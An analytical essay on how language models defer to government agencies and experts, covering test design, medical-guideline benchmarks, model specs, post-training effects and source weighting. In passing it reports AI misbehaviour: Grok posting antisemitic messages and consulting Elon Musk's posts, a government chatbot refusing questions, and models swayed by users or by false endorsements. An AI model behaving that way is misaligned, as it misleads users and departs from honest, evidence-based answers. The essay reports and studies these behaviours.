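In this case, official advice conflicted with published evidence for about nine months, in one country, and the evidence was only observational. A randomised trial settled the matter in 2015. Among 640 high-risk infants, 17.2% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at the age of five, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them. A test item set in 2000 would check whether a model notices that confident advice has little evidence to support it. That is worth testing, but the model should then express doubt rather than contradict the advice.

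In the third case, an agency abandoned a correct position. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had stated on a web page that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, it changed the page to say that this claim was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025), a furious commentary on the change, links it to the views of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary.

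Studies can show that any effect of vaccines on autism must be small, although no number of them can rule out every possible effect. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found an autism rate 7% lower in children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 2% higher. A 2025 study of 1.2 million Danish children found that autism was no more common in those who had received more aluminium from early childhood vaccines.

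Other institutions kept the old position. CNN (2025) directed readers to professional bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics for accurate information, and quoted Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation, who said that peer countries in Europe, the UK, Canada and Mexico still held that vaccines do not cause autism. A model that defers to medical experts would reject the CDC's new text, while one that defers to government agencies would accept it. A test that treats "official" and "expert" sources as one category can't distinguish these models.

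### Hindsight and matching cases

Current models have been trained on plenty of text about how the first two disputes ended. If a model answers that COVID-19 is airborne, it is also giving the WHO's present position, so the answer doesn't show that the model would contradict the WHO. Similarly, if a model whose training ended before November 2025 answers that vaccines don't cause autism, it may just be repeating the CDC's old page.

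A tester could get around this by using an old model whose training ended between the official claim and its correction, though such models are scarce and weak by current standards. Or the tester could disguise the case by inventing a virus, an agency and a laboratory, while keeping the evidence as it stood at the time. Some models will recognise the original anyway, so the tester should ask them afterwards which real case it resembles and drop the items they identify. The cleanest method is to collect disputes that are still open, record the models' answers now, and wait for evidence to settle them. That could take years, and the institution will presumably turn out to be right in most of them.

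The test also needs cases where the institution was right, and the dissent in them should look about as respectable as the dissent in the cases where it was wrong. In March 2020, a French study of 36 patients seemed to show that hydroxychloroquine cleared the coronavirus, while the WHO said no drug had been proven to work. Large trials later found no benefit. This is a good match for the airborne case because the agency and month are the same and there was published evidence on the other side. A claim that phone masts spread the virus would be a poor match, since a model could reject it just for sounding like a conspiracy theory.

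Famous errors are also an unrepresentative sample, because people have written about them so often that models have probably learned the corrections unusually well. A test should include obscure errors too, such as a treatment guideline that a professional society quietly withdrew.

### Scoring both kinds of case

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and agencies are right on 950 of them. A model's overall score is

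score = r × F_right + (1 − r) × (1 − F_wrong)

where r is the share of questions on which the agency is right, F_right is the model's follow rate on those questions, and F_wrong is its follow rate on the rest. The table compares two hypothetical models with a program that always repeats the agency's answer.

| | Model A | Model B | Always repeats the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate when the agency is right | 98% | 90% | 100% |
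| Follow rate when the agency is wrong | 90% | 40% | 100% |
| Overall score | 93.6% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| Agency errors rejected, out of 50 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct claims rejected, out of 950 | 19 | 95 | 0 |

Model A scores five points higher than model B, although it misses nine out of ten of the agencies' errors. The program that never detects an error scores higher than both. A developer who chose models by overall score on questions like these would favor models that defer to the agencies.

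But 95 of the 125 official claims that B rejects are correct, so which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an agency's error is k times as harmful as rejecting a correct claim, the total harm is 19 + 45k for A and 95 + 20k for B. B does less harm when k is above 76/25, or about 3. Missing an error could easily be that much worse when an agency has set a safe dose too high. For childhood vaccines, wrongly rejecting the official advice might be the worse mistake.

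Reporting both follow rates is better than averaging a model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, because it lets readers apply their own weights. The average would be 54% for A, 75% for B and 50% for the program, but it counts each question the agency gets wrong as heavily as 19 it gets right, and there is no particular reason to choose that ratio.

With separate rates, the tester can also include far more institutional errors than would turn up naturally. With only 50 errors, B's measured follow rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. An error is suitable for the test only if the contrary evidence is strong enough to outweigh the agency's record, as in the food-safety example.

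### Agreement with trusted publishers

One existing benchmark scores models on their agreement with institutions and counts more agreement as better. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google, 2023) defines trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or controversial matters. The researchers collected 20,871 claims fact-checked by journalists at publishers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. Their main test uses the 14,225 claims with a clear verdict of true or false. The prompt gives the model the date and country of the fact-check and asks whether the claim is true.

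Fact-checkers had rated 88% of these claims false, so a model that always answered "no" would agree with them 88% of the time. The researchers avoided this trap by averaging the model's agreement on true claims and on false ones:

| Version of Google's PaLM 2 | Agreement on claims rated true | Agreement on claims rated false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| Small | 67% | 77% | 72% |
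| Large | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The average adjusts for the imbalance between true and false verdicts but not for the imbalance between right and wrong publishers, because every verdict counts as correct. If a fact-checker had relied on the WHO in April 2020 and rated "COVID-19 is airborne" false, a model that answered "yes" would lose marks.

Fact-checkers aren't official bodies, but they often rely on them. In an example from Bashlovkina and colleagues, an Indian publisher checks whether scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid, and advertises the central bank's answer in its headline. A central bank is a very good source on which of its banknotes are valid. But if an agency is wrong about how a virus spreads, fact-checkers who rely on it will repeat the error, and it will end up in the test's answer key.

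Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that trusted publishers make mistakes, and they propose the measure for cases where establishing the truth isn't practical. It seems reasonable as a measure of agreement, but a developer might treat the score as accuracy and train models to raise it. Separating out the old verdicts that publishers later corrected would turn the dataset into a two-sided test, although there might be too few corrections to estimate the follow rate precisely.

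The scores also depend heavily on wording. When the prompt was written as if by a sceptical user, the small version of the model rejected 44% of the true claims, compared with 33% for the neutral question. When the researchers stated a claim and asked for a short article about it, the model went along with about 90% of the false ones. Some of what looks like trust or distrust of publishers is therefore sycophancy towards the user, and a test of deference should keep the neutral wording.

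### What changes in medical advice can show

Medicine is a good source of institutional errors because its institutions publish dated conclusions and revise them. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turns systematic reviews from Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, into 16,501 questions. Each has three possible answers: the evidence supports the treatment or claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the answer changed for 512.

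The researchers put these 512 questions to eight models without supplying any documents. The models gave the outdated answer between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Random guessing among the three options would give it 33% of the time. On a measure that balances the three answers, six of the eight models matched the outdated answers better than the latest ones, but always by less than five points. These results are better evidence that the models had learned little about these questions than that they favored outdated conclusions.

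Most of the changes weren't corrections of errors either. In 2011, Cochrane's reviewers wrote that only larger trials could show whether long-term antibiotics prevent urinary infections in susceptible children. By 2019, they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. The reviewers of 2011 were right to say they didn't know. The older answer was "insufficient" for 237 of the 512 questions and the newer answer was "insufficient" for 160. No question can be in both groups, since its answer changed, which leaves

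512 − 237 − 160 = 115

questions on which the reviewers went from supporting a claim to refuting it, or the reverse. Those 115 would be the place to look for institutional errors, though a tester would still have to check what evidence was public before each change.

Vladika and colleagues also searched the Dolma corpus for the titles of the reviews. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, presumably because people had had longer to cite them. This fits the idea that models learn a claim because it appears often, and suggests that a correction is at first much rarer than the claim it corrects. However, the search counted titles, and a page can mention a review in order to dispute it.

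*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test that distinguishes old knowledge from guessing. Its 721 questions are about changes between two versions of a professional society's guidelines. The options are the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible answers that match neither version, and "I don't know".

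| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | The two other answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% |

(The remaining answers were "I don't know" or unusable.)

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as the average of the two answers that were never correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was about three. So when the stronger models were wrong, they mostly picked an answer that used to be right. This is much clearer evidence of stale knowledge than the Cochrane results, although outdated advice may also be easier to mistake for the truth than an answer that no society ever gave.

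Models' accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance is rarer in training text. A tester should therefore check whether a model knows about a correction, even one published before the cutoff.

Their results also count against the shortcut of asking a model to answer as if it were March 2020. When the researchers asked what an older guideline had recommended, models were only 25 to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. In a further test, which asked about the same advice for different years from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in roughly the right year in less than 4% of cases. Search tools didn't reliably help, even on current advice, where their effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 6.

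In both studies, the correct answer is whatever the institution said most recently. A model that always repeated the latest official advice would get full marks, so neither study can detect whether a model defers too much to an institution's current position.

### When the new evidence is in the prompt

A model that gives outdated advice from memory may just not know about the update. To rule out this explanation in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes in clinical guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 then graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important about the new recommendation.

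| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Even the best model fell 20 points short of fully applying changes that it had nearly always recognised. Using a model as the judge doesn't fully explain the gap, since two clinicians who graded 300 answers found a larger gap than GPT-5 had found in the same answers. They judged that 144 of the 300 didn't fully apply the change, and that 61 of those 144 were clinically wrong.

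The detailed results for Qwen3-4B suggest that adherence to the old guideline explains few of these failures. The model failed to apply the change fully in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9%, so at most about one in seven of the incomplete answers can have involved outdated advice. Many of the others left out a condition, such as which patients the advice covers, or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but made no clear difference to how often it fully applied the change.

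Outdated content was more common when a society had changed how strongly it recommended something (10.7% of answers) than when it had added new advice (3.0%). This could matter for institutional errors because an institution may soften a mistaken claim before dropping it. A model that misses the softer wording would keep asserting the claim more firmly than the institution does.

Zeng and colleagues took the new evidence from the updated guideline itself, so they didn't test whether a model will side with evidence against an institution. Their results do show that a model can get the answer wrong even when it has the evidence and no authority contradicts it. In the simplest cases, we can separate staleness from deference by supplying the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. But this isn't quite enough, because a model that can't apply a study properly may look deferential.

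### Separating staleness from deference

Running each case with four prompts would separate these explanations. The made-up figures below show how often a model gives the official answer in 100 cases where the institution was wrong.

| What the prompt contains | Official answer given |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 70 |
| The question and the contrary evidence | 30 |
| The same, plus the official claim attributed to an anonymous blog | 35 |
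| The same, plus the official claim attributed to the agency | 55 |

Adding the evidence to the prompt reduces the official answers from 70 to 30, so in about 40 cases the model was out of date or lacked the evidence. In the other 30, it gives the official answer even though the prompt contains good evidence and names no agency. It may have misunderstood the evidence, or it may have learned the claim too firmly for one study to change its answer. Restating the claim adds 5 official answers regardless of the source. Attributing it to the agency instead of a blog adds another 20, and only those 20 directly measure trust in the agency.

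Some trust in an agency is reasonable, so the tester should also run the same prompts on matching cases in which the agency was right. If naming the agency adds 20 points in both sets of cases, the model's trust doesn't depend on whether the evidence against the agency is good or bad. If it adds 20 points when the agency was right and only 5 when it was wrong, the model is adjusting its trust to the evidence.

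The peanut case suits the first two prompts, because decades of leaflets and parenting advice may still contain the old recommendation. The CDC case suits the last two, because the tester can present the new text with and without the agency's name, next to the Danish studies. If a model denies a link between vaccines and autism when the text comes from a blog, but becomes unsure when the same text comes from the CDC, it is responding to the agency rather than to new evidence.

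### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The site advertises "simple answers only from official government sources". This restriction applies to the documents the chatbot uses when it answers and didn't change how Google or Musk's company had trained the models. Its answers therefore show the effect of giving unofficial sources no weight when answering, but they aren't evidence about weighting sources in training.

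For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC, so a faithful summary of the official source on autism could be inaccurate. The chatbot may also be unable to draw on the studies needed to correct that answer unless a government page discusses them.

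When the official documents are right, the same restriction can help the chatbot reject false claims, even the president's. President Trump had claimed that the United States required children to get 72 "jabs". Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that the chatbot denied this, explaining that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also used official statistics to contradict Trump's claims that grocery prices had fallen sharply and that Americans pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, quotes answers denying that widespread fraud changed the result of the 2020 election and attributing recent global warming largely to human emissions.

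In these answers, the chatbot followed the records of statistical agencies and other federal bodies over the statements of a president. It was right because the records were the better evidence in these examples. But both sources were official, so the answers don't show that a model can resist authority, or what the chatbot would do if the records were wrong.

Some of the chatbot's answers soon changed. According to Weissert, it began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Legum found that it stopped answering the question about grocery prices that afternoon but was answering such questions again by the evening. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the next day the chatbot refused to discuss election fraud but still rejected Trump's claim about the "worst inflation" ever.

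*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) found that on the same morning, the chatbot refused to answer some users and told others that Biden had won. The administration may have changed the chatbot's hidden instructions. But experts told Lotz that the variation could also come from chance, differences between Gemini and Grok, or stored answers that the site reuses for up to two hours.

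A tester who asked each question once would have got different results at different hours. Any test of deference should therefore repeat its questions and record the dates. It should also count refusals separately. If refusals counted as not following the institution, a chatbot that declined every disputed question would have a follow rate of zero when the institution was wrong, even though it had corrected no errors.

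## What a model should say when it disagrees with an official position

Suppose a model has weighed the evidence about a food additive and estimates a 28% chance that the food-safety agency is right, as in the earlier example with fiftyfold evidence. Someone then asks it whether the additive is safe. The developer influences the answer through post-training, which can strengthen or offset what the model learned from its corpus.

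### How post-training changes the odds

In one common form of post-training, the developer rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with. If this training works perfectly, the result is

odds of the official answer afterwards = odds before × exp((reward for the official answer − reward for the dissenting answer) / β)

where exp is the exponential function and β is the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example of a crawl with tripled official documents, the wrong official answer ended up with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Suppose the two rewards differ by twice β, which multiplies or divides the odds by exp(2), about 7.4. If the reward favours the official answer, its probability rises to 97%. If it favours the dissenting answer, the probability falls to 38%.

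A developer could overweight institutional text in pretraining and still end up with a model that rejects an institution's error, but only if the people or programs that assign rewards during post-training recognise the error first. Yao and colleagues found that post-training strengthened the influence of a professor's endorsement in three model families, while Waight and colleagues found that post-training in Chinese weakened the effect of Chinese state media.

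### What the written rules ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty and calls this epistemic cowardice.

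A model that followed these rules would still agree with a reliable agency nearly all the time, because the agency's record is part of the evidence. Under other passages, Claude should be wary of promoting its own views and should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This guidance is little help when the consensus is wrong.

Askell and Carlsmith are much more cautious about actions than about statements. They want Claude to behave conventionally in most cases, because it often lacks context, can't always check claims and may be dealing with someone who is trying to deceive it. They also limit what companies that build on Claude can tell it to do. A health ministry could instruct its Claude chatbot to decline questions about a disputed drug, but not to give patients false information that could deceive them or endanger their health.

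OpenAI (2025) put more emphasis on sources in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. On factual questions, the model was to use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there were several perspectives, it was to give each one attention in proportion to how widely it was accepted and how well the evidence supported it. The most widely accepted position usually also has the best evidence, but when an institution is wrong, the evidence favours a less accepted one.

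One of the Spec's sample answers, a paragraph against conversion therapy, opens with what major medical bodies have found. Its conclusion is well supported, but a model trained on many such examples might learn to cite institutions where it should give evidence.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains a strong default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it. This rule covers sycophancy toward users, but the endorsement tests suggest that a model can resist users and still give in to a cited expert.

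Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters here because institutional errors are difficult cases.

xAI went furthest in telling a model to distrust institutions. In May 2025 it began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, which told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July it added that Grok should assume subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness from the instructions for Grok's replies on X within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic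 messages there.

Telling a model to discount a whole class of sources gives it a fixed bias in the other direction, since some news outlets have good records and others don't. The model may also defer to a different authority instead. That same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when Grok was asked what it thought, it had looked for what the company or Musk might have said.

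A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models the government buys to be truthful, to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires them to be ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favour.

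The truthfulness rule, read literally, requires a model to contradict the government when the evidence does. But a government agency decides whether the developer has complied and can cancel the contract for noncompliance. A developer might therefore hesitate to let its model dispute, say, the CDC's 2025 text on vaccines and autism.

### Whether models obey

Developers admit that their models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Askell and Carlsmith say much the same about Claude.

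OpenAI has published some measurements. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 short conversations, each designed to test one clause of the Spec as it stood in March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer from 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. (The top-scoring model was also the grader, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.)

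These figures are very weak evidence about deference. The 596 conversations cover 225 clauses, or about 2.6 conversations per clause, so each clause is tested only roughly. Guo and Wolfe also used simple everyday requests, not ones designed to mislead the model. GPT-5.4 did well on this broad test, but Kumar and Chopra's results show that it is still easy to mislead with a false endorsement.

Grok 4.20 followed false endorsements even more often. The researchers presumably tested it without xAI's sceptical instructions, which are part of xAI's own products, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that those instructions failed. A fair test would run the same questions with and without the instructions and include cases where the source is right.

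### Grading by expert consensus

In post-training, rules about calibration compete with other pressures, such as grading against what experts consider a good answer. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

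HealthBench is a test, but its criteria also shape a model's behaviour if a developer keeps the version that scores best or uses similar criteria as rewards. The made-up example below shows how this could penalise an answer that correctly disputes a guideline.

| Criterion | Points available | Repeats the guideline | Reports the guideline and disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the recommended limit | 8 | 8 | 8 |
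| Suggests asking a clinician | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains the uncertainty in the evidence | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises against the guideline | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Score | | 12/15 = 80% | 9/15 = 60% |

The dissenting answer is more informative but scores 20 points lower. If the developer used these scores as rewards with β = 0.1, the 0.2 gap would be twice β, and training would multiply the odds of the first kind of answer by about 7.4.

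Penalties like this are usually useful, since most answers that contradict medical guidelines are wrong and some are dangerous. Physicians, not agencies, write the criteria, and they may know that a guideline is out of date. HealthBench also has a category for responding well under uncertainty. The penalties push a model towards error only when the physicians share the institution's mistake. To limit this, a developer could have reviewers re-examine the criteria that penalise dissent whenever important new evidence comes out. The developer could also award points for stating the official position accurately, separately from any points for agreeing with it.

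### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Whether a model should ever override an agency depends partly on an older dispute in philosophy. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them, if the person has good grounds to think that believing the authority will lead to the truth more often than working it out alone. If you consult a doctor because she judges symptoms better than you do, combining her judgement with your own will tend to bring back the errors you were trying to avoid.

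In "Experts and Peer Disagreement" (2018), Jennifer Lackey argues that experts are better seen as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence among others. Her main objection to Zagzebski's view is that someone who has set their own reasons aside can't use them to notice that an authority has said something outrageous. A defender of Zagzebski can reply that an outrageous claim shows the speaker isn't a reliable authority. But to recognise the claim as outrageous, the listener seems to need the reasons they were supposed to have set aside.

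Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which an agency is right 950 times and a model's own judgement is right 850 times. Always following the agency beats always following the model, by 95% to 85%. But the model could follow the agency except where it is very sure that the agency is wrong. Suppose there are 40 such questions. If the model is right about 25 of them, it corrects 25 errors and introduces 15, for a total of

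950 + 25 − 15 = 960

If the model is right about only 15, the total is 940. So always following the agency is better only if the model is wrong more than half the time when it is surest that the agency has made a mistake. A test with real institutional errors and matching cases could show whether that is true, which a model's overall accuracy can't.

What a model should say probably depends on the evidence behind the official position. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of studies in several languages, so it can detect that the main study an agency cites tested a different dose, or that a foreign regulator reached the opposite conclusion. In such cases it has something to add, and Lackey's view fits well. But a model can't run a trial, examine patients, or see the confidential data that companies send to drug regulators. If a regulator's position rests on such data, the regulator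 may have already considered the model's reasons for disagreeing, along with evidence the model lacks, and Zagzebski's advice is close to right.

Lackey's view can handle both situations, because a model can treat an authority's word as evidence and still give it nearly all the weight. How much weight the model gives its own reasons should depend on whether the agency has already taken them into account, as in Elga's example of the weather forecaster. Always deferring may still be the safer rule for a weak model that can't tell these situations apart.

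### Loi's audit and proposed rules

To weigh a source as evidence, a model has to judge the quality of an argument separately from the credibility of whoever makes it. Loi (2026) reports in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that current models often confuse the two. In 26 exploratory runs, an auditing program showed Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o a short policy argument, asked the model to rate its strength from 0 to 1, and then attributed the same text to a series of German or Swiss sources.

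In one run, Sonnet 4 gave a rating of 0.65 to an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt when the argument had no source. The rating fell to 0.60 when the source was a leader of the centre-left SPD, because the position didn't fit that party's usual stance. In another run, the rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when Sonnet 4 read it as coming from a politician known for fiscal conservatism, because such a person would presumably need strong reasons to change sides. In eight runs, the ratings didn't change.

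Each run was usually a single conversation, so earlier ratings could have influenced later ones. Loi therefore followed it up with a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, which collected 2,976 ratings in separate requests. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about US policy on AI:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
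|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If Sol simply distrusted CODEPINK, both of CODEPINK's ratings should be lower than the College Republicans' by about the same amount. To test this, Loi compared the two gaps:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301

The effect of the source depended on the argument. Sol may have marked the national-security argument down because it was unexpected from an anti-war group, but the study didn't vary expectation separately from familiarity or expertise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 also showed such effects on some German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o's effects were small throughout.

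The study looked at advocacy groups and parties, so it doesn't measure deference to agencies. But it raises a worry about how models treat agencies' corrections. An agency's admission of a mistake is usually more credible because it is unexpected and embarrassing. A model that gives less credence to out-of-character statements might trust the correction less than the original error. As far as we know, nobody has tested this.

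Loi proposes giving models explicit rules for forming and expressing beliefs. Under what Loi calls the Platonic approach, models ignore sources and judge each argument on its merits. Loi accepts this for things a reader can check directly, such as a mathematical proof. But most of what models read is testimony, where knowing the source helps in judging the claim. Loi's Liberal alternative lets models consider sources as long as they do so openly and by the same standards for all sides.

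Loi lists eight principles for this, such as stating one's reasons, giving a statement extra credit when the speaker stands to lose something by making it, and revising a view in response to reasons but not to mere pressure. Loi adds four guidelines on what to look for in a source. The most useful one for official positions is to judge separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source really said it. When the model can directly check only part of a claim, Loi would have it check that part and rely on the source only for the rest. It could check an agency's arithmetic, for example, while taking the agency's word for what its inspectors found.

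The proposal would let users see where a model's answer depended on trust in an agency and challenge it there. But it would be hard to enforce. Loi accepts that two models could follow the same rules and reach different conclusions, and leaves both the training method and the auditing standards to future work. A developer would still need tests with known answers to find out whether the rules made a model more accurate.

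### How to disagree honestly

The written rules and Loi's proposal together suggest a fairly simple procedure for a model that disagrees with an official position:

1. State the official position accurately, including who holds it, when they last reviewed it and what it covers. Someone who rejects the model's view should still come away knowing what the agency advises.
2. Give the model's own estimate and the main evidence for it, with enough detail for the user to look the evidence up. This includes the agency's record and whether the agency has responded to the evidence.
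3. Say what would change the estimate. If nothing could, the model probably isn't weighing evidence.
4. Give advice about what to do separately, because it depends on the costs of being wrong as well as on what is likely to be true.

A model's advice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on what the model believes is probably true. In the example with fivefold evidence, the agency had a 79% chance of being right. If an unsafe additive would do ten times as much harm as the trouble of avoiding it, the expected harm from eating it is 0.21 × 10 = 2.1 times that trouble, so avoiding it is sensible even though it is probably safe. Conversely, a model might think that the recommended dose of a heart drug is probably too high and still tell a patient not to reduce it on their own, because too little could be fatal.

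For the additive with fiftyfold evidence, a good answer might look like this (the details are invented):

> The national food-safety agency, which last reviewed the evidence in 2021, says this additive is safe up to 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. I think that limit is probably too high, and I'd give the agency a bit under a 30% chance of being right. Two large trials published in 2024 found signs of liver damage in people who took about half that amount. I'm not more confident because the agency is usually right about additives and may have data I can't see. I haven't found a response from the agency to these trials. A third trial that found no damage would change my mind, and so would a good explanation of why the first two are misleading. Soft drinks with this additive are easy to avoid, so I'd cut down on them for now. If it's in a medicine you take, I'd keep taking it and talk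 to your pharmacist, because stopping could do you more harm than the additive.

In a real answer, the model should also name or link to the trials. If the agency had reviewed them and kept its limit, the answer would have to include that, and the estimate should usually be higher. Someone who only wanted the official limit could get the first two sentences and a short note that newer trials challenge it.

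A percentage is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that agencies turn out to be right in about 30% of the cases where it gives them a 30% chance. A developer who hasn't checked this should have the model use "probably" instead of a percentage.

### Disagreement at scale

A doctor who wrongly disputes official advice might mislead a few hundred patients, whereas a popular chatbot could give the same wrong answer to millions. Askell and Carlsmith worry about this too, and point out that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging people towards its own views. But a chatbot that repeats an agency's error also reaches millions. If N people ask and the agency has a probability p of being right, the expected harms are

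harm from disputing the claim = N × p × (harm of rejecting a correct claim)

harm from repeating the claim = N × (1 − p) × (harm of missing an error)

The audience size, N, is a factor in the expected harm of both disputing the official claim and accepting it, so it doesn't favour either answer on its own. If the claim has a 28% chance of being correct (p = 28%), disputing it does less expected harm unless wrongly rejecting it would be more than 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, times as bad as missing the error.

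Silent agreement can also mislead users, who may take it as independent confirmation. Suppose someone thinks an agency is 95% likely to be right (odds of 19 to 1) and treats a chatbot as a second source that is right 90% of the time (9 to 1). When the chatbot agrees, they multiply the odds and get 171 to 1, or 99.4%. If the chatbot was only repeating what it learned from the agency's pages, their confidence should have stayed at 95%.

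Widely used models still have good reasons to be more careful about dissent than individual people. Copies of one model all make the same mistake, so they can't correct each other the way doctors who are wrong in different ways can. People could also exploit a model's willingness to dissent by planting a fake study online for chatbots to spread. Pradhan and Goley found that even impossible statistics can sway models. A model should therefore have more than one independent study before it disputes a well-supported official claim, especially if it has only just found the evidence in a search.

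The model can still give its own estimate when the evidence is good. A developer could also publish a list of the official claims that its model disputes, with the evidence. Agencies and outside researchers could then point out mistakes, and the developer could correct the model for everyone at once.

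## Other ways to weight sources, and the experiment that is missing

Besides using post-training, developers can deal with over-deference by changing how they weight sources in the training data. The simplest change would be to stop favouring reputable sources, but then whoever publishes the most text on a subject would have the most influence.

### The case for favouring reputable sources

Anyone can now publish hundreds of versions of a false story at almost no cost. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on stories from a Russian network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets. A third of the chatbots' responses contained the false narratives. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that propagandists now use generative AI to publish more articles on at least one pro-Kremlin site.

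Suppose real newsrooms publish 50 accurate articles about an event, and a network publishes 200 generated articles with a false version, each worded differently so that they aren't removed as duplicates.

| What the developer does | Weight of correct articles | Weight of false articles | False version's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every article once | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| Triples the newsroom articles | 150 | 200 | 57% |
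| Removes 90% of the network's articles | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Does both | 150 | 20 | 12% |

Extra weight is weak protection by itself, because the network of fake sites can respond by generating three times as many articles. Most of the protection comes from removing the fakes, so the flooding argument supports blocking fraudulent sites more strongly than it supports repeating an agency's pages. But a developer can block only the fakes it recognises, and these sites were built to look like local newspapers. Favouring publishers with a known record also helps against networks that nobody has discovered yet, which is probably the best argument for it.

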